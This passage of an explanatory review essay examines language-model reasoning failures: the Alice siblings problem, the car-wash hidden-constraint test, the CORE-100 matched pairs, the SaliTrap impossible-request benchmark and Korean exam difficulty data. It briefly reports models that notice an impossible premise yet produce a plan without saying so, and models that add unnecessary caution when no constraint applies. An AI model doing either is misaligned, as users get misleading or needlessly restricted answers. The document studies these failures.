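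A swing is also more useful for working out how to fix the errors. Suppose one model makes random mistakes and is right 70% of the time on every version. Taking the majority answer from 15 attempts would make it right about 95% of the time. A second model that is always right on some versions and always wrong on others would gain nothing from this. The second case is closer to what Nezhurina and colleagues found. On version 3, most of the attempts by GPT-4o and several other models gave the same wrong answer, 4, so a majority vote would also have given 4.

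Benchmarks usually include each question in only one form, so GPT-4 would have passed the Alice problem on a benchmark that used version 4 and failed it on one that used version 3.

One detail of the set-up probably made the swings look larger. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and a low value makes it choose its favourite option almost every time. If a model gives the right answer a probability $p$ and one wrong answer the rest, then at this setting it picks the right one with probability

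$$p' = \frac{p^{10}}{p^{10} + (1-p)^{10}}$$

A shift in $p$ from 45% to 55% moves $p'$ from 12% to 88%, so a modest change in preference can look like a collapse. This is only a rough guide, because real replies involve many such choices. The researchers report that other settings gave the same main pattern. Changing the numbers in the problem shouldn't affect the preference at all, so low temperature can exaggerate the failure but not create it.

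### Whether the versions are equally hard

The argument depends on the versions being equally difficult. The answer is always M + 1, so they are equally difficult by formula. But versions 3 and 4 differ in the number of brothers, the number of sisters and the order, so the results don't show which change affected GPT-4. A family with a single sister may also be easier to picture. The control problems partly address this objection, because they changed the numbers and the order in the same way and the scores hardly changed.

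The colleagues problem is more doubtful. Matilda belongs to both Alice's circle and Bob's, and the model must count her female colleagues. Alice has M female colleagues, including Matilda, so the right count is the other M − 1, plus Alice, plus one woman from Bob's circle. A reader who forgets that Matilda is one of the M gets an answer that is too high by one. This mistake is easy to make when M is 6 but hard when M is 1, because Alice's only female colleague must then be Matilda. o3-mini scored above 90% when M was 1 and below 10% when M was 6, so part of that gap may reflect a real difference in difficulty.

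A human baseline would help, but the researchers report none. They write that adults, and arguably children, can easily solve the original question. That is plausible, but people can forget to count Alice. If people did equally well on all the versions, it would confirm that the versions are equally hard. Testing every combination of one to seven brothers and one to seven sisters, in both orders, would give 98 versions and show which feature causes the errors.

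### What the results say about generalization and benchmarks

Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models have a generalization deficit, meaning they fail to recognize the same problem when its details change. They also argue that standard benchmarks make the models look more capable than they are, partly because test questions leak into the training data. They acknowledge that the larger models sometimes reason through the question perfectly, but describe this ability as fragile.

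The researchers tested in two ways whether the question had leaked into training data. They first tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which solved the original question almost every time, including a version with Bob in place of Alice. It did badly on a close variant, not yet published, that names both a sister and a brother. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question, mixed with ordinary instructions. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original but stayed low on the unpublished variant.

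This shows that leaked questions can produce such a pattern, but not that they did for Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out only weeks after the question became public, which left little time for the question to enter the training data. The new variant may instead have been harder for the model.

The broader conclusion about benchmarks is partly right. A high score on competition mathematics does not guarantee success on the friends problem. The score may still reflect real ability, because a model can be good at one kind of problem and unreliable at another.

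### One family of questions

All these problems ask, in some form, for a count that must include a person left out of the number given in the text. The researchers call this lack of variety a key limitation of their work. They also compared their results with those on GSM-Symbolic, a test that varies templates of GSM8K problems in a similar way. GPT-4o's score varied by only 0.07 on GSM-Symbolic but by 0.67 on the Alice question, and Llama 3 8B averaged above 0.69 on GSM-Symbolic but below 0.15 on the Alice question. The researchers suspect that GSM8K problems had leaked into training, but it is just as possible that the Alice question exposes an unusual weakness.

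Other kinds of question show similar effects. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) reports that changing the length of the answer options, but not the questions, raised a small Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 60 to 89 or lowered it to 36. GPT-4o lost 25 points when the type of problem changed, though such a change could also make a question harder.

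As a remedy, Nezhurina and colleagues suggest having a program generate many fresh problems of different kinds. *REASONING GYM* (2025) does this for both training and testing. On its easy settings, o3-mini and R1 were consistently accurate on most tasks, while strong models without reasoning training failed a substantial fraction. Reasoning models did better here than on the Alice problem, but a single accuracy figure per task would hide any large differences between versions of the same problem.

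### Publicity and newer models

The Alice question is now better known. The Decoder and heise online's *Reasoning Fail* reported on it, and The Decoder also gave the formula for the answer. *From Chains to Graphs* (2026) demonstrates a reasoning method on a version with four brothers and three sisters. A model trained on such text may have learned the solution, as with "strawberry", so a correct answer today is weak evidence of general ability. A wrong answer, or correct answers to only some versions, would still be informative.

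The newest large models that Nezhurina and colleagues tested, R1 and o3-mini, date from January 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested newer models on a different subject. It gave GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models new multiple-choice questions on relativity in classical mechanics, which concerns how motion appears to different observers. All three were right nearly every time on 11 of the questions. On another, GPT-5.2 was right 7% of the time with reasoning off and 90% of the time at high reasoning effort.

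These questions are not trivial, since only about 31% of students answered one of them correctly. Still, as on the Alice question, the models tended to choose the same wrong answer on a question that students also found hard, while the students' wrong answers were spread over several options.

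## Walking or driving to the car wash

Models often get the question about Alice's brother wrong because they leave Alice out of the count. In February 2026, people noticed a similar omission in a question with no arithmetic. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Many models recommended walking because the distance is short.

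The need to bring the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that decides the answer. It competes with the stated distance, which would be a good reason to walk on most errands.

### The first tests

On 15 February, a user called Kévin posted the question on the social network Mastodon, along with replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral, all of which recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post then drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

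Four days later, Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, published Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model got the question without any other instructions, and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single attempt, 42 chose walking and 11 chose driving.

Opper then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right all ten times: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models. Another 33 were wrong every time, and the remaining 15 gave mixed answers. GPT-5, for example, was right seven times.

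The repeats also showed that a model can reach the right answer by accident. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first attempt, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It gave the same argument in all ten repeats but chose walking each time. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still chose walking.

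### Whether the question is trivial

Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options. Only 71.5% chose driving, which is far fewer than Wunderlich had expected and too few for the question to count as trivial. Seven of the 53 models did better than the people, and GPT-5 did about as well.

What this figure shows about the question depends on why the other 28.5% chose walking. Some probably weren't paying attention, since Wunderlich describes participants as having two buttons and no time to think. But random tapping is unlikely to explain all the errors. Half of all random taps land on "drive", so 57% of participants would have had to tap randomly to produce that many wrong answers. It is more likely that inattentive participants noticed "50 meters" and chose walking without thinking about the car, which is the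 mistake the models seem to make.

The forced choice may also have caused errors. Participants who wondered where the car was could not ask. Others may have thought the question was whether such a short trip is worth driving. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, argues that the wording isn't really ambiguous, because listeners assume the normal situation unless told otherwise. Here they would assume that the person is with their car, the car runs, and the person wants to wash it at the place they mention. This is a good argument about what the question means, but it doesn't show that people in a quick survey will interpret it that way.

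In *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky sees such challenges as tests of whether a model can work out what the user intends. She finds it unsurprising that a deliberately unclear question gets a bad answer.

Opper could have helped to separate these explanations by asking the same people whether to walk or drive to a postbox 50 metres away to post a letter. The share who chose driving would show how many people answer carelessly or prefer driving whatever the errand. Without this control question, the 71.5% figure measures how people answer in a two-button survey, and people with more time might do much better.

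The human errors also do little to excuse the failures of the 33 models that chose walking every time. Those models had to write out their reasons, which were mostly about fuel, efficiency and the environment. A person who explained their choice in that much detail would have a good chance of noticing that walking would leave the car at home.

### How distance changes the answer

A model might answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed three tests in *The Model Says Walk* to tell these reasons apart. In the most controlled test, they varied the distance and measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred each answer.

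The models did not write a reply in this test. The researchers added the word "Final:" after the question and calculated how probable each model considered "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means that the model assigns a higher probability to "walk" than to "drive". At a score of 2, for example, "walk" is about seven times as probable.

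The researchers calculated this score for 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a question about going out for coffee, which has no hidden constraint, so walking makes sense when the shop is near. A model that understood that the car must be at the car wash should score below zero on the car wash question at every distance. If the model only weighed the constraint against the distance, its score should fall with distance as it does for the coffee shop, but start lower.

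All seven models showed the second pattern. Their car wash and coffee curves had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car wash curve was lower by 2.0 to 10.1 on average. Qwen3-32B, for example, had a score of 8.4 for coffee 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. The constraint moved the score toward "drive", the correct answer, but "walk" was still more than 130 times as probable. The model first preferred driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

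Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six wordings tested. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b preferred driving in all six. Its preference for walking scored only 0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away, and the constraint lowered its score by about 2.5 on average, enough to make driving the preferred answer at every distance. Li and colleagues conclude that it was right because its preference for walking was already weak, not because it treated the constraint as decisive.

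That conclusion is less certain than the one about the other six models. A model that understood the constraint could still be more confident about driving at 100 kilometres than at 10 metres, so a falling curve that stays below zero isn't clearly a flaw. But other tests support the researchers' view. In Opper's test, gpt-oss-120b chose to drive in only one of ten attempts.

The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test with a petrol station and a tyre shop. The tyre shop is a questionable example because the expected answer is to drive there on a flat tyre. Elsewhere, the same paper gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of an action that a hidden constraint rules out. In further tests with prices and heavy purchases, the curves again had similar shapes, but the constraint had a larger effect, and most models chose correctly at every value.

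The models had to answer directly, without writing a reasoning trace, so the curves don't show whether reasoning would make the constraint decisive.

### Which constraints models miss

To find out how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday choices and collected free-form answers from 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, a hidden constraint rules out the choice that seems convenient. The researchers divided these constraints into five families. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to those 142 prompts, averaged over all the models and for DeepSeek R1 alone.

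| Constraint | What the model must notice | Average of 14 models | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | An object has to be at the destination, such as the car at the car wash | 61.5 | 57.8 |
| Procedural | A step or opening time gets in the way, such as a closed shop | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Scope | The place doesn't offer the service, such as tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9 | 87.6 |
| Capability | The method can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0 | 98.8 |
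| Validity | A necessary condition doesn't hold | 93.3 | 95.5 |

Presence constraints were the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models. R1 got nearly every capability constraint right but missed about two in five presence constraints. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60% on presence constraints, Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%.

Accuracy also depended on the strength of the misleading cue. For 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote versions with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. In the car wash scenario, the car wash was "literally 50 meters" from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue. This fits the distance test, where a longer trip made the wrong answer less attractive.

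Another model marked the replies. Two people checked a sample of 300 and agreed with the model's marks 89.7% of the time, so marking errors are unlikely to explain the large gap between presence and the other families.

The researchers also rewrote the scenarios so that the constraint no longer applied. In one, the person goes to the car wash to buy a gift card, so they can walk. Average accuracy fell from 84.2% on the prompts with a constraint to 73.9% on these, which suggests that some models answered the original prompts correctly because they favoured the cautious option. But the rewrites changed more than the constraint. They differed in length from the originals by about ten words on average, and only four of the 100 pairs the researchers checked met their standard for a minimal edit.

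### One hundred matched pairs

For the third test, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios. Each has one version with the hidden constraint and one without it, and the two differ by at most a few words. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp". A couch is too heavy to carry on foot, but a lamp isn't.

The researchers started with 141 candidate scenarios. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the better action and that action differed between the versions. Two other people compared the versions side by side to check that nothing else had changed. Ten models then chose between two labelled options, seven times for each version, and a program extracted their choices.

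The program avoided a problem that the researchers found separately when they used a model to mark answers. They told the model about the constraint and asked it to mark answers to both versions, and it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions where the constraint did not apply.

Their main measure is selectivity, which shows how far a model's choice changes when the constraint disappears. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model chooses the action that the constraint requires, such as driving, when the constraint applies. Let $p_R$ be the probability that it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the constraint. Then

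$$S = p_A - p_R$$

GPT-5.4 chose the required action 92% of the time when it was necessary and 31% of the time when it wasn't, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that always answers "drive" would have $p_A = p_R = 1$ and a selectivity of zero, but it would get a perfect score on an ordinary test, which includes only questions where the constraint applies. A model that chose at random would also have a selectivity of zero, because it would choose driving half the time in both versions.

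To compare selectivity with ordinary accuracy, the researchers average the accuracy on both versions, which gives $(1+S)/2$. This average is 0.805 for GPT-5.4, so testing it only with the constraint present would overstate its ability by about 11 percentage points. The average is 0.5 for the model that always recommends driving.

| Model | Required action, constraint present | Same action, constraint absent | Selectivity |
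|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
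| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

All ten models made more errors when the constraint was absent than when it was present. The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied but came fourth on selectivity. R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. The confidence intervals of the top five overlap, so their exact order is uncertain, but all five clearly scored above the bottom four.

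Selectivity gives both kinds of error equal weight, though they often aren't equally serious. Someone who walks to the car wash without the car can't wash it, but someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card. A user might reasonably prefer a model that sometimes recommends an unnecessary drive. Selectivity is still useful because it shows whether the constraint influenced the answer, which accuracy on one version can't show.

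Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the human raters, who had a selectivity of 0.867. The human figure is optimistic because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters chose the required action when the constraint applied and at most one in five chose it when it didn't, so the raters' selectivity had to be at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The raters were also trained and paid, unlike the participants in a quick survey. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a fair baseline would need new raters.

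The car wash scenario seems to have failed this selection. Its identifier in the earlier set of 500 prompts, A1-001, appears in a list of 15 candidates that the researchers dropped for failing validation even after a rewrite. The list doesn't show which part of validation it failed, so the raters may have disagreed about the version without the constraint or found the wording unnatural. Still, the failure is another sign that the question is less clear-cut than it looks.

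Of the 100 scenarios, 16 have presence constraints, and models again missed these most often. Averaged over the ten models, $p_A$ was 0.73 for presence and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other families. On presence questions, GPT-5.4 chose the required action 47% of the time, R1 85% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro every time. GPT-5.4 chose it in all its answers to the other questions. Unnecessary caution, where models over-apply a constraint, was about equally common in all five families, so only the tendency to miss constraints is specific to presence.

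Models that missed constraints did better when the prompt included them, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 87% to 98%, whereas an equally long remark about the couch's fabric had almost no effect. The model could therefore apply the constraint once it was in the prompt.

### Prompts that seemed to help

If models can apply a constraint once it is written down, prompting them to write it down should help. Jo tested this on the car wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each prompt 20 times. Without special instructions, the model never recommended driving. A prompt that made it set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised its score to 17 out of 20. Giving it facts about the user instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the score to only six. All the additions together gave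 20 out of 20.

The four steps seem to have helped by getting the model to state the goal. In all 17 correct replies, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, but in the three wrong ones it described the task mainly in terms of the person. The question is about how the person should travel, so a model that never restates the goal can easily overlook how the car gets there.

A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found that the benefit depends on the surrounding instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, was right 100 times out of 100 with the short prompt. When Jo put the same four steps inside an interview-coaching product's instructions, which ran to more than 60 lines, the model was right zero times out of 20 with one user profile and six out of 20 with another. The longer prompt included an instruction to start with specifics,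 which seems to have made the model answer before reasoning. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then explained that the car had to be there. GPT-5 Chat made a similar mistake with "blueberry" when it gave the number before spelling the word.

Li and colleagues' argument shows that both studies lack a control. Jo never asked a version of the question where walking was right, so the prompts may have made the model favour driving in general. The follow-up didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so the perfect score doesn't show how much the steps contributed.

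Li and colleagues tested four prompts on the matched pairs with four models. Telling the models to think step by step changed selectivity by at most 0.013. Breaking the goal into steps raised R1's selectivity by 0.041, the only reliable improvement in 12 planned comparisons. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal raised $p_A$ by 0.004 and $p_R$ by 0.049, so it became slightly less selective.

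GPT-5.4 missed about half of the presence constraints. Getting all 16 of those scenarios right would have raised its $p_A$ by about 0.085. Listing the conditions raised $p_A$ by only 0.004, so it did almost nothing for the kind of question that the model got wrong.

Another prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the question was missing and check whether its answer would still work. With this prompt, R1 chose the cautious action far more often when no constraint applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy with the constraint present hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have detected this decline.

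The evidence against prompting isn't entirely consistent, however. On the earlier 500 prompts, listing the conditions raised the share that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. The share rose both with the constraint (71.8% to 82.4%) and without it (58.9% to 70.9%), so greater caution doesn't explain the gain. Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose too, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on questions with a constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The two sets differ in scenarios, answer format and marking, and the researchers say they can't identify which difference matters. Listing conditions may help when a model writes free-form advice but not when it picks one of two options.

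### Requests that cannot work

In the car wash question, one of the two options works, but some requests can't be carried out as described. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tests models on SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests built on an impossible premise. The right response is to point out the problem instead of producing a plan.

In one request, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel, carrying at most 8 kilograms per trip at 8 yuan per trip, and the user asks for the number of trips and the total cost. A model that does the arithmetic gets 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the funnel. Another user plans to study the day after tomorrow to improve a grade from an exam that is already over. A third wants to pay at a supermarket with game tokens from an amusement park.

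Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, R1 in 23.8% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 8.8%. Eight models scored below 30%. Models did worse when a request contained more irrelevant numbers, and the average request had six. The irrelevant numbers in the fruit questions had a similar effect.

These scores don't show how often models fail on impossible requests in everyday use, because the researchers kept items only if a model had failed them. Four models took turns answering candidate requests: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When one of them spotted the trap in a naturally worded request, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the request to hide the trap better. Claude Opus 4.7 also did the judging during construction, and all four models are among the 12 in the results. The selection therefore pushed every score down,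 probably by different amounts for different models, which makes the ranking unreliable. Wu and colleagues say that they designed the set to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are.

Some models notice the trap and comply anyway. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, did this in 44.0% of its replies, and Kimi-K2 in 42.4%. The published rate of compliance after recognizing the trap is 86.2% for GLM-5.1, but it leaves out replies in which the model recognized the trap and refused. With those replies included, the published figures imply that GLM-5.1 complied in about 56% of the replies that showed awareness of the problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 17%.

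Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models knew that the requests were impossible. They took the cases in which four models had noticed the trap but complied, and asked again in other ways. In one version, they removed the story and asked only whether the underlying claim was physically possible, such as whether an open funnel can hold loose sand. The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. A general hint that the premise might be impossible worked almost as well for three of the models, but only 60.1% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6.

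The researchers conclude that the story suppresses knowledge that the models have. This is plausible for the compliant replies, but those replies had already mentioned the problem the first time, so it isn't surprising that the models could identify it again. The researchers did not repeat the questions where the reply never mentioned the problem, which are the harder cases. The result therefore doesn't show that models know the relevant fact whenever they miss a trap.

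Prompts seemed to help much more on SaliTrap than on the matched pairs. Telling the model to check first whether the job was possible with the given tools and conditions raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. To show that the prompt improves judgement, the test would need matching requests that are possible, such as moving the sand with a bucket. It would also need a human baseline, since some people would probably start calculating too.

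### Thinking mode and the car wash

Chris Hay, another IBM researcher, said in the company's article that models that fail the car wash question are typically small or have thinking switched off. Opper's results support this only in part. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, and the non-reasoning version was never right. Kimi K2 Thinking was right twice, and Kimi K2 Instruct was never right. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, while GPT-5.2, a much newer and stronger one, was wrong every time. Opper used each company's default settings, so these results don't show how GPT-5.2 would do with its reasoning effort set higher.

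The most direct comparisons come from Christopher Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. He tried 89 combinations of product, setting and date in ordinary chat apps between March and May 2026. According to *The Carwash Test*, which describes his method, he opened a new chat each time, asked once and judged the first reply. He wrote only that the car is dirty, not that the user wants to wash it, so his question is slightly more ambiguous than the original.

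In ChatGPT, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking with thinking off. With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 recommended driving. The four wrong replies with thinking off were identical, word for word, which suggests that they came from a single source inside the product and are better counted as one failure than as four.

Other companies' models did not follow the same pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 failed whether thinking was on or off. xAI's Grok 4.3 failed in its automatic mode after two seconds of thinking but passed in its fast mode after four seconds and in its expert mode after 23.

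A trace from DeepSeek R1 shows how thinking can also do harm. In April, the model reached the right answer, driving, then decided that the question was a riddle and switched to walking. Claude Opus 4 similarly abandoned a correct answer when it counted two games. In May, R1 again treated the question as a riddle but kept the right answer. Horrocks attributes the change to an update by DeepSeek, but he had only one reply from each month. If R1 was right half the time in both months, a wrong reply followed by a right one would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

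Newer results are also harder to interpret because the question is famous. Danilevsky says models have now learned it, so a right answer may come from the training data. The same may be true of counting the r's in "strawberry", which ChatGPT claimed in April to have mastered. Matched pairs reduce this problem, since a model that has only learned to answer "drive" will fail when the user wants a gift card and could walk.

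Running the same model with thinking on and off could also show whether thinking makes it check where the car is or just makes it favour driving. Li and colleagues ran the ten models only at their default reasoning settings, so their results can't separate these two effects. R1's second place shows that a reasoning model can be selective, but the pairs include no run of the same model with thinking off.

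## Exam questions with known human error rates

Researchers chose many of the questions in the earlier cases, such as the unpuzzles and the impossible requests, because a model had got them wrong. Questions chosen this way can't show whether a model fails more often on easy questions than on hard ones. To find out, researchers must first measure how hard each question is for people, then give the same questions to models.

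In the 2024 *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues found that language models fail more often on items that people find harder, a pattern called positive difficulty concordance. ChatGPT 3.5 had shown no such pattern in Dreyfuss and Raux's test. But Zhou and colleagues found no range of easy items on which the models made no errors. Those models had no reasoning training, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning models would be more reliable on easy items.

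### How a positive correlation allows errors on easy questions

A correlation shows whether two quantities rise together, regardless of where either starts. The table uses invented numbers for 500 questions, sorted into five groups of 100 by how many people get them wrong. Each of the three imaginary models makes 40 errors, so all three score 92%.

| Group of 100 questions | Average share of people wrong | Errors, model A | Errors, model B | Errors, model C |
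|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1% | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Second | 21% | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Third | 41% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fourth | 61% | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Hardest | 81% | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Correlation with people | | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The error rates of models A and B both correlate perfectly with people's across the five groups, but only model A has a range of questions that it never gets wrong. Model B fails four of the easiest questions, where a typical person fails one.

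Users may also see more errors on easy questions than on hard ones because they ask more easy questions, even with a positive correlation. Suppose someone asks model B 90 questions like those in the easiest group and 10 like those in the hardest. They should expect about 3.6 errors on the easy questions and 1.2 on the hard ones, although the model's error rate is three times as high on the hard ones.

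Correlations in real studies are well below 1, so many individual questions depart from the trend.

### Ten years of the Korean entrance exam

One large set of this kind comes from South Korea's university entrance exam, which about half a million people take each year. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects 664 mathematics questions from the 2014 to 2025 exams and, for 339 of them, gives the share of examinees who answered wrongly. These error rates come from the online service of Korea's public education broadcaster, which gathers answers from a large share of the examinees straight after each exam.

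The models received a picture of each question, or a machine transcription if they could read only text. They had to produce a short answer even when the exam had offered five options. In one setting, the models were prompted to give only the answer. In the other, they could work the problem out, using a thinking mode, a higher effort level or a separate reasoning version where one existed.

Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 8.8% to 93.2%, Claude Opus 4.5's from 13.3% to 87.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 37.4% to 99.4%, which is all but two of the 339 questions. The table gives the combined accuracy of all the models, grouped by how hard the questions were for examinees.

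| Tier | Examinees who got it wrong | Questions | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | up to 50% | 148 | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Medium | 51–75% | 113 | 32.5% | 69.7% |
| Hard | 76% or more | 78 | 25.3% | 58.6% |

Both parts of the 2024 finding hold here. Models made more errors on the questions that examinees found harder, and with reasoning they still got 17% of the easy ones wrong. However, the average covers models with very different error rates, including some with two billion parameters and Gemini 3 Pro, which made almost no errors at any difficulty level.

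The label "easy" is also generous, since it covers questions that up to half of the examinees got wrong. The broadcaster publishes error rates only for questions worth three or four points, so the set leaves out the simplest ones, which are worth two. The set therefore tests models on moderately easy school mathematics and contains few questions that nearly everyone would get right.

The examinees' error rate predicted the models' accuracy better than the points that examiners had assigned to each question did. The error rate explained only 27% of the variation in average model accuracy between questions when the models reasoned little, and 18% when they reasoned more. The points explained 15% and 5%, respectively.

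### More reasoning at the hard and easy ends

On the hardest questions, reasoning mattered more than model size. Of the 23 questions that at least 93% of examinees got wrong, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL solved none when it had to answer immediately, while the thinking version of the 8-billion-parameter model solved nine. On one of these questions, from the 2022 probability and statistics exam, the larger model answered 13 when the correct answer was 191. The smaller model wrote about 9,600 tokens of reasoning and was right in all five attempts.

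Park and colleagues call this anti-scaling because the smaller model does better. The comparison is unfair, since hardly anyone could answer such a question in three tokens. When the researchers let the same 32-billion-parameter model work through the problems, it also solved nine.

More reasoning sometimes made a model fail easier questions that it could already solve. Of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of examinees got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B had 11 that it usually got right with less reasoning and usually got wrong with more. Qwen3-30B had seven and gpt-oss-120b had four.

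One exam question had the answer 4, and 38% of examinees missed it. With a prompt that asked only for the answer, gpt-oss-120b replied correctly after about 580 tokens. When allowed to reason at length, it wrote 3,000 to 4,000 tokens and wrongly answered 4√13 or 16 in all five attempts. A Korean model used the Lambert W function, which is well beyond school mathematics, on a different question, which only 24% of examinees missed.

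These losses are small, and the two Qwen figures combine the effects of more reasoning and separate training, because "more reasoning" meant switching to a separately trained version of the model. When only the prompt changed, the counts fell to three for each model, or 1–2% of questions. In the examples for Qwen3-VL-32B, the model also wrote about 950 to 3,600 tokens in the supposedly low-reasoning runs, though it averaged five tokens with the answer-only prompt. Those runs must have used a different prompt that let it write out its steps.

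The results for gpt-oss-120b don't quite fit a pattern in which the longer setting helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. The model's overall score fell from 74.9% to 67.6% with the longer setting, a net loss of about 25 questions. Only four of the clear reversals were among the 204 easier questions, so much of the loss apparently came from harder ones.

### Three patterns across model families

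Park and colleagues also fitted a straight line for each model, with the examinees' error rate on each question along the bottom and the model's error rate up the side. A slope of 1 means that when a question is harder by ten points for people, it is harder by ten points for the model. A slope of 0 means that human difficulty makes no difference to the model. They sorted the lines into three patterns:

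- Weak models that answer at once fail nearly everything, so their lines are fairly flat and high. Qwen3-VL-2B had a slope of 0.44.
- Weak models that reason, and strong models that don't, have slopes closer to 1. Qwen3-VL-2B rose to 0.88 with reasoning, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had slopes of 0.74 and 0.81 without it.
- Strong models that reason make fewer errors than examinees at nearly every level, and their lines are flat and low. GPT-5.1 fell to 0.14, Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.32 and Gemini 3 Pro to 0.01.

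Reasoning makes a weak model's errors more like people's and a strong model's errors less so. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that gets every question wrong or every question right has a flat line, whatever kinds of question it finds difficult. Gemini 3 Pro made so few errors that its slope shows almost nothing about which kinds of question it gets wrong.

The published lines also conflict with other results in the paper. The line for Gemini 3 Pro gives an impossible, negative error rate at every level of difficulty. The line for GPT-5.1 without reasoning gives an error rate of about 50% on a question that half of the examinees missed, but the model got more than 90% of all questions wrong in that setting. The slopes are therefore only a rough guide.

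### Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain

The paper's own score, Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG), measures whether reasoning helps a model more on hard questions or on easy ones, relative to people. It starts by counting the questions in a tier $b$ on which the model's error rate is higher than the examinees' ($a_b$) and those on which it is lower ($\bar{a}_b$). The share on which the model does worse than people is

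$$\text{SCF}_b = \frac{a_b}{a_b + \bar{a}_b}$$

DRG compares how much this share falls in the hard tier ($H$) and the easy tier ($E$) when reasoning goes from off to on:

$$\text{DRG} = \left(\text{SCF}_H^{\text{off}} - \text{SCF}_H^{\text{on}}\right) - \left(\text{SCF}_E^{\text{off}} - \text{SCF}_E^{\text{on}}\right)$$

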